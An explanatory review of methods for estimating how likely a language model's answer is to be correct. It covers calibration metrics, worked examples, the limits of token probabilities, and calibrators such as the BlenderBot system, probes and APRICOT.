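# Estimating how confident to be in a language model's answer: external calibrators, fine-tuning and methods that need no token probabilities

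## What confidence in an answer means and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text a user gives it. People mostly use one by asking it questions. Some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Confidence estimation means estimating the probability that a given answer is correct.

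*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives a small example. Asked for 952 − 55, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answers 897 with a stated confidence of 61%. This answer is correct and easy to check. Confidence matters more when the reader can't check the answer, as with the paper's examples of economic forecasts and open scientific problems. Users can act on a reliable confidence level, for instance by passing a case to a human doctor when an automated diagnosis comes with low confidence. If the level is unreliable, they may trust faulty answers or doubt accurate ones, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) points out.

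The target model is the model that answers. Its confidence in an answer is a number p from 0 to 1. The correctness label y is 1 if the answer is judged right and 0 if it is judged wrong. A program can mark arithmetic answers, but with free text a person or a second model has to decide whether, for example, "the author of Hamlet" counts as a match for "Shakespeare". The labels therefore contain some errors, which affect any score that uses them.

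Confidence is also narrower than uncertainty, though people often use the words as opposites. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "confidence" for belief in one specific answer and "uncertainty" for the spread of belief over all possible answers. A model that divides its belief between 1912 and 1913 has one level of uncertainty about the question and a separate confidence for each year.

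### Calibration

A confidence of 61% on a single answer cannot be accurate or inaccurate by itself, since the answer is simply right or wrong. Any test needs many answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. Perfect calibration demands this at every level of confidence:

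Pr(y = 1 | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Nobody can check that condition exactly. Confidence can take any value in the range, so a test set may hold one answer at 0.613 and none at 0.614. The usual way round this is to sort the answers into M bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, if M is ten) and to compare two averages inside each bin: acc(B), the share of answers that are correct, and conf(B), the mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, with fuller bins counting for more:

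ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total number of answers. Zero is the best possible value. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Bars that end below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that ECE is sensitive to the width of the bins and to how much the answers inside them vary. Some researchers therefore draw the bins differently. Lin and colleagues put an equal number of answers in every bin and take the unweighted average of the gaps, which they call the mean absolute deviation (MAD).

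### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

GPT-3's 61% confidence in a correct answer scores (0.61 − 1)², or about 0.15. If the answer had been wrong, it would have scored 0.61², or about 0.37. Lower is better, and a method gets the worst possible score, 1, if it is completely certain and wrong every time.

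Brier devised the score at the US Weather Bureau for forecasts of rain, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). People there worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score well instead of writing down what they expected. A score that removes this temptation is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well.

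The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If an answer is correct with probability q and the stated confidence is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. This result depends on squaring the distance between confidence and label. If the penalty were the distance itself and q were 0.7, reporting 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1.0 would give only 0.30. Log loss, which most neural classifiers minimise in training, is also proper. Its penalty is −log p for a correct answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

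### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Someone with time to double-check only a few answers mostly cares about their order: the wrong ones should sit at the bottom of the list. The measure for this is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

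AUROC = (pairs where the correct answer has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold for accepting an answer falls. Doctors judge diagnostic tests in the same way, and *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes the area as the probability that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

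Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, treat calibration and this kind of sorting, which they call failure prediction, as separate tasks. A small example shows why the separation is necessary.

### Ten answers, two methods

Suppose a target model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Method A assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. Method B assigns 0.9 to five answers, all correct, and 0.5 to the other five, two of which are correct.

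| | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Method B | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.857 |

Method A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 for each of the seven correct answers and 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the three wrong ones, so the Brier score, their average, is 0.21. The AUROC is 0.5 because the correct and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

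Method B's answers fall into two bins, one with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 1.0, the other with confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.4. The gap is 0.10 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.10. The squared error is 0.01 for each of the five answers at 0.9 and 0.25 for each of the five at 0.5, so the Brier score, their average, is 0.13. There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in the other 6. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 3)/21 = 0.857.

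So B is worse calibrated, but almost anyone would still prefer it. A user who checks the five answers B marked 0.5 finds all three mistakes. Method A doesn't indicate which answers to check, and checking five at random would find 1.5 mistakes on average.

Brier's paper contains nearly the same case. It rained on three of ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the modern figure, so 0.42 is equivalent to Method A's 0.21. The ten actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19. Brier concluded that forecasts are not necessarily useful just because they match observed frequencies well, and that the most useful ones generally lie near the extremes. Statisticians call this closeness to the extremes sharpness. Gneiting and Raftery remark that forecasts from the historical average are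 calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

B's fault is also easier to repair. Changing every 0.9 to 1.0 and every 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.12, and leaves the AUROC unchanged. This is histogram binning, one of several after-the-fact corrections that Guo and colleagues describe. It replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. In practice the accuracies have to come from a separate set of labelled answers, and the correction holds only if later questions resemble that set. A difference between the questions a method learned from and those it is later used on is called a distribution shift. No similar correction can repair Method A, because it gives every answer the same confidence and would still do so after the correction.

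Any of the three scores can mislead when used alone. If Method B divided all its confidences by ten, to 0.09 and 0.05, its AUROC would stay the same because the order of the answers would not change, but its ECE would rise to 0.63. ECE can also mislead, since it depends on the choice of bins. The original Method B has a mean confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7, so using a single bin for the whole range would lower its ECE from 0.10 to zero.

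The Brier score reflects both calibration and sharpness, which makes it the best single number of the three, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. A constant, perfectly calibrated confidence scores 0.25 on questions the model gets right half the time and 0.09 on questions it gets right 90% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of cases. If one experiment reports a Brier score of 0.15 and another reports 0.20, we can't tell from the scores alone which method is better.

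### Why token probabilities fall short

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The product of the token probabilities in an answer is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. For an older kind of model that picks one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", the probability of the chosen label is used directly as the model's confidence.

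Free text breaks the link, because the product is the probability of a wording, while the user wants the probability of a claim. Say that a model puts 90% of its probability on answers that all mean the same thing, spread evenly over thirty phrasings. Each phrasing then has a probability of 3%. A rival claim with only one natural phrasing and a probability of 10% would look more than three times as likely. Lin and colleagues note that one can sometimes add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases, but for a complex claim they are too many and too hard to delimit. (Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, is one response to this problem.)

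Length also distorts the product of the token probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.36, however sound the answer is, so researchers often normalise for length. Normalising does not help with a false sentence made of likely words, such as Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Hu and colleagues add that training on human preferences often skews token probabilities, as do the settings that control how a model picks its next token.

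The other limit is that many commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities, at least for their newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for token probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers can reach Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for token probabilities as "Ignored" and the response field as "Always empty".

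Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Google's cloud service would return the probability of each chosen token and of the top alternatives. Later a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, and the reply was that the 3.X models no longer provide them. Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machines can still read its token probabilities.

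### Three families of methods

Researchers have tried three main ways to get a better confidence estimate. An external calibrator is a separate model that learns to predict whether the target model's answer is correct, and it needs earlier answers labeled for correctness. Fine-tuning trains the target model further so that it states a well-calibrated confidence in words or numbers (a verbalized confidence, like GPT-3's 61%). This requires training access and computing power, and usually labels. Text-only methods either ask an unmodified model how sure it is or ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. The second approach requires extra queries.

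These needs limit which methods can be used in practice. Some external calibrators read the target model's internal states, which the owner of a commercial model rarely exposes. Fine-tuning requires the owner's permission, and OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists it as "Not supported" for that model. Text-only methods work with black-box access, meaning that the user can only send and read text. Sampling can still be slow and expensive. Anthropic's compatibility layer, for example, returns exactly one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. A text-only method can produce a confidence without any labels, but checking whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time requires a set of answers marked right or wrong.

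## A calibrator that reads a model's internal states: the BlenderBot experiment

A language model turns its input text into long lists of numbers, one list per token, and recalculates them in each layer. These lists are its hidden states, or internal states, and the model computes its logits from those in the last layer. If the hidden states contain some information about whether an answer is right, a second model may be able to detect it. An early test of this idea used BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook.

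### Forerunners in question answering

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) started from the probabilities that three language models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2, gave to a limited set of candidate answers to each question. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. The models were poorly calibrated, with an ECE on multiple-choice questions of 0.231 for T5, 0.225 for BART and 0.244 for GPT-2. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question answering, did better, with an accuracy of 77% and an ECE of 0.095, but on a harder test its accuracy fell to 44% and its ECE rose to 0.222. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, UnifiedQA put practically all its probability on respiration and none on photosynthesis.

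They then tried several ways to improve UnifiedQA's calibration. Fine-tuning it to widen the gap between the right candidate and the wrong ones cut the ECE from 0.095 to 0.057. Temperature scaling, which divides every candidate's score by one fixed number to make the probabilities less extreme, lowered it to 0.049. XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.055 using the model's confidence and features such as the length of the question.

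Two other methods changed the text. Jiang and colleagues added up the probabilities of several paraphrases of an answer, because the model could give equivalent answers very different probabilities. For one question, it gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated" 0.94. They also gave the model a passage from Wikipedia. Each change lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.051, but the Wikipedia text also lowered accuracy from 77% to 74%. The best combination of methods, which left out XGBoost, reached an ECE of 0.044. On the harder test, temperature scaling without the text changes did slightly better than that combination (0.075 against 0.079).

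In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) trained an XGBoost classifier to predict whether a question-answering model's answer was right. Its input was the average of the model's final hidden states, along with 17 simpler features such as the model's top probabilities. On a mix of two reading-comprehension tests, the classifier's predictions were correct for 67.4% of answers, compared with 58.2% for predictions based only on the model's top probability.

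They also built a calibrator with no access to the question-answering model. Its features came from BERT, a general-purpose language model, which processed only the question and the passage. This calibrator was correct 63.5% of the time. Using only the question-answering model's hidden states instead raised that to 65.8%.

Researchers use the term "external calibrator" loosely. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, cite Jiang and colleagues for it, but most of Jiang and colleagues' methods fine-tune the target model or adjust its probabilities. Only their XGBoost method trains a separate predictor. Xiong and colleagues apply the term to the BlenderBot calibrator, which fits it much better.

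### How the BlenderBot system works

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, wanted a chatbot to sound sure only when it was likely to be right. BlenderBot was a good subject because it was often wrong. Asked whether a kilogram of feathers or of stone is heavier, it chose feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material." It got 4.8% of questions right on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. Its standard settings also required replies of at least 20 tokens, so it couldn't reply with just "I don't know".

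Paid annotators first labeled whether each reply expressed ignorance, doubt or confidence, and whether it was correct. They set aside replies that ignored the question. All three annotators agreed on correctness for 94% of replies, but on certainty for only 44%. Many replies resembled "I don't know, but I know that...", which fits two of the three certainty levels.

Human labels cost too much for most of the training data, so the researchers automated both judgements. A program marked a reply correct if it contained one of the accepted answers, and the annotators agreed with 85% of these "correct" labels. A BERT classifier, trained on 2,000 human-labelled replies, judged certainty. When it marked a reply confident, the annotators agreed 90% of the time.

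The calibrator is a small neural network that takes BlenderBot's hidden states for the question and the reply as input. It transforms each state, keeps the largest value in each dimension and turns the result into a probability that the reply is correct. Mielke and colleagues trained it on 50,000 trivia questions with BlenderBot's replies and the automatic correctness labels. Its input never includes the accepted answer.

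A probability alone does not change how the chatbot talks. For that the researchers used control tokens, which are markers added to a model's input that training has linked to a certain style of output. They had one for admitting ignorance, one for doubt and one for confidence. Training BlenderBot to follow them took two stages:

1. The researchers took 25,000 trivia questions, attached to each the control token that matched the certainty of BlenderBot's original reply, and fine-tuned BlenderBot to produce that reply. They dropped incorrect and off-topic replies. The resulting model followed the tokens, but changing the token often changed the answer too. With the confidence token, only 57% of the questions that BlenderBot had originally answered correctly stayed correct.
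2. They fine-tuned BlenderBot again, this time with its original reply in the input and a further control token for "same answer" or "different answer". The target was the first-stage model's reply. The token was "same" if both replies were correct and "different" if only one was. They discarded cases where both were wrong, because there are too many ways to be wrong. In use the token is always "same", and 88% of the correct answers now stayed correct under the confidence token.

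In the finished system, BlenderBot writes a reply, the calibrator estimates the probability that it is correct, that probability determines the control token, and the fine-tuned model rewrites the reply in the matching tone. The researchers chose the cut-offs by trying many values on 1,000 test questions, which they excluded from the final results, and keeping those that made confident replies correct most often. Probabilities above 0.375 led to the confidence token and all others to the doubt token, so the token for admitting ignorance was never used.

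So a confident reply from this system can still be more likely wrong than right. Rewriting a reply to express doubt doesn't correct it either. BlenderBot first described a frogmouth, which is a bird, as an animal that lives in freshwater. The rewritten reply was "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish."

### How good the calibrator was

The calibrator's ECE of 0.018 is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every reply a constant 4.8% would score zero under the usual formula, as Method A's constant 0.7 did. Mielke and colleagues compared each bin's accuracy with the bin's midpoint, and under their version the constant 4.8% would score 0.023.

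Log loss is more informative here. Always predicting 4.8% would give a log loss of about 0.193, and the calibrator got 0.165, so it learned to tell some replies apart. It gave only 28 replies in the test set a better than even chance of being correct. It gave its highest probability, 0.78, to the claim that the pancreas produces insulin, and 0.73 to the false claim that Darth Vader's son is Anakin Skywalker.

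The researchers also trained calibrators on less information. One that used the hidden states for the question but not for the reply got a log loss of 0.180. A fine-tuned BERT that used only the words got 0.164, no worse than the full calibrator, so on this evidence BlenderBot's internal states added nothing measurable. Mielke and colleagues suggest that some kinds of question, such as those asking "who" or "which", are hard for the chatbot and that BERT can detect this from the wording.

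The full system still changed the chatbot's behaviour a great deal. The final comparison used 3,793 test questions and human labels throughout:

| | Original BlenderBot | With calibrator and control tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that sounded confident | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of confident replies that were correct | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Share of all replies that were correct | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The share of confident replies that were correct almost tripled, to 38.9%. Confident mistakes fell from about 917 to 44, but confident correct replies also fell, from about 145 to 28, so the system now expressed doubt about most of its correct answers. With only 72 confident replies, the 38.9% could plausibly have been anywhere from about 28% to 50%. Some of the gain didn't need a calibrator. When the researchers used the doubt token every time, 0.7% of replies still sounded confident, and 22.2% of those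 were correct.

### Predicting success before there is an answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. To make the labels, they had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", which pushed the prediction towards two thirds.

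P(IK) is therefore a confidence about a question, and it is the same whichever answer the model then gives. The researchers trained one version on trivia only and another on four kinds of task. They trained neither version on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

| Test | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
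| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that under distribution shift a model can rank questions well but give inaccurate probabilities. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was almost five times what it was after training on arithmetic. On the last-word task, the trivia-only version had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time.

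Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for any model. They took two models of similar ability but different training data, and looked at questions that one answered correctly and the other didn't. On average, each model's P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it could answer itself, so self-knowledge seems to play a small part. P(IK) also responded sensibly to new information. For an obscure question about which state has a certain rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers supplied the Wikipedia article.

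*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a follow-up, uses the model's text instead of an extra output. It trains a model so that its reply to "Do you know the answer?" matches whether it can answer. In one example, before this training, the model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", it replied that it did not know.

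### Probes and adapters

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, asked whether frozen hidden states are enough to estimate confidence in an answer. They compared two main designs on versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, two model families with public weights. The first was a probe, a small network that takes the hidden states of an unchanged model, much like Mielke and colleagues' calibrator. The second used LoRA to add small trainable adapters to a copy of the model, so that its hidden states could change, while the original model still wrote the answers. In the best version of this second design, the copy also received a written question asking whether the answer was correct.

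The training data contained about 20,000 graded answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the free-text ones. In a check, its estimates of accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 16.8 points for string matching, the method used for the BlenderBot labels.

On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone beat simpler methods, such as asking the unmodified model whether its answer was true, but good results on free-text questions required the adapters. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and gains tapered off after about 5,000. Even when trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on free text, the adapters outperformed a probe trained on free text.

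Results on programming problems, which the training data did not include, were mixed. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.662 to 0.851 and the ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214. For LLaMA-2 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.800, but this model had solved only two of the 62 problems, far too few to measure an AUROC well. Its ECE and that of a third model got slightly worse.

Kapoor and colleagues found more signs that much of the information that predicts whether an answer is right lies outside the target model. They swapped the answers in the training data for wrong ones and kept the original labels, so that only the questions could help. Adapters trained on this data still did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, though clearly worse than adapters trained on the real answers. Classifiers built on general-purpose sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's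 meaning) also roughly matched the probe. Mistral 7B predicted when LLaMA-2 7B would be right better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

### What newer probes have found

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) confirms that hidden states can predict correctness before the model has written any code. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of a programming task predicts, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether the model's code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gives 0.657, but it is a weak baseline. The earlier experiments suggest that a classifier trained on the full text would be a stronger one.

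*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a tougher comparison, testing its probe against surface features. The probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features did about as well at telling one question from another. The probe still had some signal when comparing two answers to the same question, where question difficulty cannot help.

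How well the question text alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly also depends on the subject. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier given only the question text reached an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but just 0.53 on medical exam questions, barely above chance. The paper's explanation is that hard reasoning tasks look hard, while success on a medical question depends on whether the model has learned the fact. If so, hidden states should be most useful for factual questions whose wording gives no clue to their difficulty. Probes can also help during a task. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a reasonably well-calibrated probe to decide when a model should stop and ask a teacher a question.

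The main limit is still access, since the owners of commercial models rarely expose hidden states or weights. The results with BERT, sentence embeddings and Mistral suggest that a calibrator can work without this access, because in each case a separate model predicted the target model's mistakes without using its internal states. Later calibrators such as APRICOT need only the target model's text.

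## A calibrator that reads only text: APRICOT

APRICOT, short for "auxiliary prediction of confidence targets", is a small language model that takes a question and the target model's answer and gives a confidence. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict how often the target model was right on similar questions, rather than whether each answer was right, as Mielke and colleagues had done with their BlenderBot calibrator.

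### How the training works

1. The researchers put about 12,000 questions to the target model and keep its answers. A program marks an answer correct if it contains the reference answer word for word, or if the two share enough of their wording.
2. An embedding model turns the questions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.
3. HDBSCAN, a clustering program, groups questions whose lists lie close together. It finds the number of clusters by itself. The researchers only set the minimum size, which was three questions.
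4. For each cluster, they calculate the share of questions that the target model answered correctly. This share is the training target for every answer in the cluster.
5. They fine-tune DeBERTaV3, a general-purpose language model of the same type as BERT, on the questions and answers. For answer i in cluster C, training minimises the squared error

(pᵢ − accuracy of the target model on C)²

APRICOT uses the clusters only during training. Estimating confidence in a new answer takes one run of DeBERTaV3 and no extra queries to the target model. The method needs labelled answers, though, so *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it separately from black-box methods that need no training.

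Lin and colleagues had already used the accuracy on each type of arithmetic task as a training target, but they knew the types in advance. Clustering takes the place of these types when questions don't come already categorized.

### An invented cluster

Suppose HDBSCAN groups four questions about capital cities, and the target model gets three of them right. (Honiara is the capital of Solomon Islands. Vanuatu's is Port Vila.)

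| Capital of | Target model's answer | Right-or-wrong label | Cluster target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Wellington | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fiji | Suva | 1 | 0.75 |
| Samoa | Apia | 1 | 0.75 |
| Vanuatu | Honiara | 0 | 0.75 |

If the calibrator can't distinguish these questions, it gives all four the same confidence, and a confidence of 0.75 minimizes the squared error with either kind of target.

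The two kinds of target have different effects only when the calibrator can tell the questions apart. Training on the labels then moves its confidence towards 1 on the first three questions and towards 0 on Vanuatu, while training on the cluster target keeps all four at 0.75. The labels add useful information if Vanuatu's capital really is harder for the target model, but if the mistake was bad luck, a calibrator that learns the label is memorising noise.

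Most real clusters were even smaller than this one, with only three questions, so the targets for one of the target models bunched around 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. In a cluster of three, an answer's own label makes up a third of its target, so the target still holds some information about that answer. Ulmer and colleagues cite a proof that the calibration error of a similar grouping method shrinks to zero with unlimited data, but an average over three answers is far from that limit.

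The quality of the clusters also varied. One contained three questions about fluid ounces in an imperial pint, which are probably about equally hard. Another grouped questions about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, IBM's chess computer and an Apple handheld device. Questions about a given text were harder to cluster well. One cluster consisted of questions like "Who was murdered?", and there is little reason to expect these to be equally hard when they refer to different stories.

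Ulmer and colleagues checked the clusters by measuring how similar the questions in each one were. For trivia questions, the average similarity between embeddings was 0.60 within clusters and 0.00 for random pairs. This isn't surprising, since HDBSCAN used embeddings to form the clusters. Word overlap is a more independent check, and it was 0.39 within clusters and 0.11 for random pairs.

### Results on trivia and reading comprehension

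The researchers tested APRICOT on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage that the target model is given. The target models were Vicuna 7B, which has public weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Vicuna answered 58% of the trivia questions and 44% of the CoQA questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered 85% and 55%.

Each cell below gives AUROC / ECE / Brier score. Sequence likelihood is the probability of the answer's text, adjusted for length. The stated percentage is the confidence the target model gave when asked.

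| | Vicuna, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Vicuna, CoQA | GPT-3.5, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.79 / 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.08 / 0.32 | 0.70 / 0.11 / 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.52 / 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.63 / 0.01 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.25 / 0.34 |
| Calibrator trained on right-or-wrong labels | 0.81 / 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.65 / 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.82 / 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.81 / 0.13 / 0.19 |
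| APRICOT with cluster targets | 0.83 / 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.82 / 0.04 / 0.18 | 0.81 / 0.02 / 0.18 |

APRICOT had the best AUROC in every column, though on CoQA it tied with the calibrator trained on plain labels. It beat sequence likelihood by a small margin on trivia (0.83 against 0.79, and 0.72 against 0.69) and by a larger one on CoQA.

GPT-3.5's stated percentages had a lower ECE than APRICOT on trivia (0.01 compared with 0.06), but their AUROC was only 0.63. Their Brier score was about 0.13, the same as a constant confidence of 85% would have had. APRICOT's 0.12 is only slightly better, so none of these methods added much on questions that GPT-3.5 mostly answered correctly.

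On CoQA, where GPT-3.5 was right much less often, the ECE of its stated percentages rose to 0.25. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) explains that stated confidences cover a narrow range, so they can look well calibrated only on questions that are easy for the model, and nobody knows in advance which those are. When the researchers asked Vicuna to rate its confidence with a phrase from "Very Low" to "Very High", it did so for only 19% of the trivia questions.

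Cluster targets gave a much lower ECE than right-or-wrong labels in all four columns, but the two calibrators were also trained with different losses. The one trained on right-or-wrong labels used log loss instead of squared error, with weights that made right and wrong answers count equally overall. This trains a calibrator as if half the answers were right. GPT-3.5 got 85% of the trivia questions right, so the weights would make the calibrator's confidence in its answers too low, which may account for some of the higher ECE.

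*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing 12 target models with four styles of prompt on four sets of questions. Calibrators trained on plain right-or-wrong labels, without Ulmer and colleagues' weights, came out best more often than APRICOT did, but the results varied a lot with the prompt. For Gemma 2 27B on questions from Google searches, the plain-label calibrator had an ECE of 0.046 against APRICOT's 0.087 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt contained example answers instead, APRICOT did better, with 0.092 against 0.146.

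### Difficulty or content?

To find out what APRICOT learns from, Ulmer and colleagues trained versions on different inputs. These are their AUROCs:

| Input | Vicuna, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Vicuna, CoQA | GPT-3.5, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Question and answer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Question and answer with reasoning | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

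The calibrator does fairly well when given only the question. For GPT-3.5 on trivia, including the answer adds almost nothing, so the calibrator there is mostly estimating how hard the question is. In the other three columns, including the answer adds about 0.1.

Ulmer and colleagues write that the target model's reasoning brought a further gain, but it lowered three of their four AUROCs and left the other unchanged. It did reduce Vicuna's ECE on trivia from 0.09 to 0.07. Adding the target model's stated confidence to the input reduced GPT-3.5's ECE on trivia more, from 0.06 to 0.03, without changing its AUROC.

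It makes sense that a small calibrator would rely on the question's difficulty. If it hasn't learned the capital of Vanuatu, it can't detect that Honiara is wrong, but it can learn that the target model often gets questions about small countries wrong. That is enough to decide which questions to pass to a person, but much less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question. Even when including the answer improves the calibrator's estimates, the improvement may come from the answer's form, such as an odd length or a hesitant phrase, rather than its content. Ulmer and colleagues call for more research into which parts of the input matter, because a calibrator may learn such shortcuts.

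The APRICOT paper also warns that a calibrator may do worse under distribution shift, such as on unfamiliar questions or certain groups of people. For safety-sensitive uses, it recommends checking both the answers and the confidences, and fine-tuning further if necessary. The paper's tests always drew training and test questions from the same collection. A calibrator that has learned how difficult questions are seems especially exposed to shift, since it has not learned how accurate the target model is on new kinds of question. What it has learned also goes out of date when the developer updates the target model.

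Training can fail even without a shift. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) trained APRICOT with default settings for three GPT-4.1 models on four sets of questions. The AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.54, close to chance. On one set of science questions, the ECE for the largest model was 0.966, so confidence and accuracy were almost as far apart as they can be. This looks more like failed training than a fair test of the idea. Ulmer and colleagues had tried 50 combinations of training settings for each target model and set of questions. Mbacke and colleagues accept that tuning would probably help but count the need for it as a disadvantage.

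Mbacke and colleagues' own method uses the target model's results on similar questions as an input instead of a training target. For each new question, it looks up the 20 most similar ones in a labelled collection and records which of them the target model got right. A simple classifier combines this record with scores that measure how much 20 extra sampled answers differ in meaning. It reached AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.91. But the similar questions seem to have contributed little. When the researchers replaced the sampling scores with the target model's stated confidence, the classifier's AUROC was at most 0.035 higher than when using stated confidence alone.

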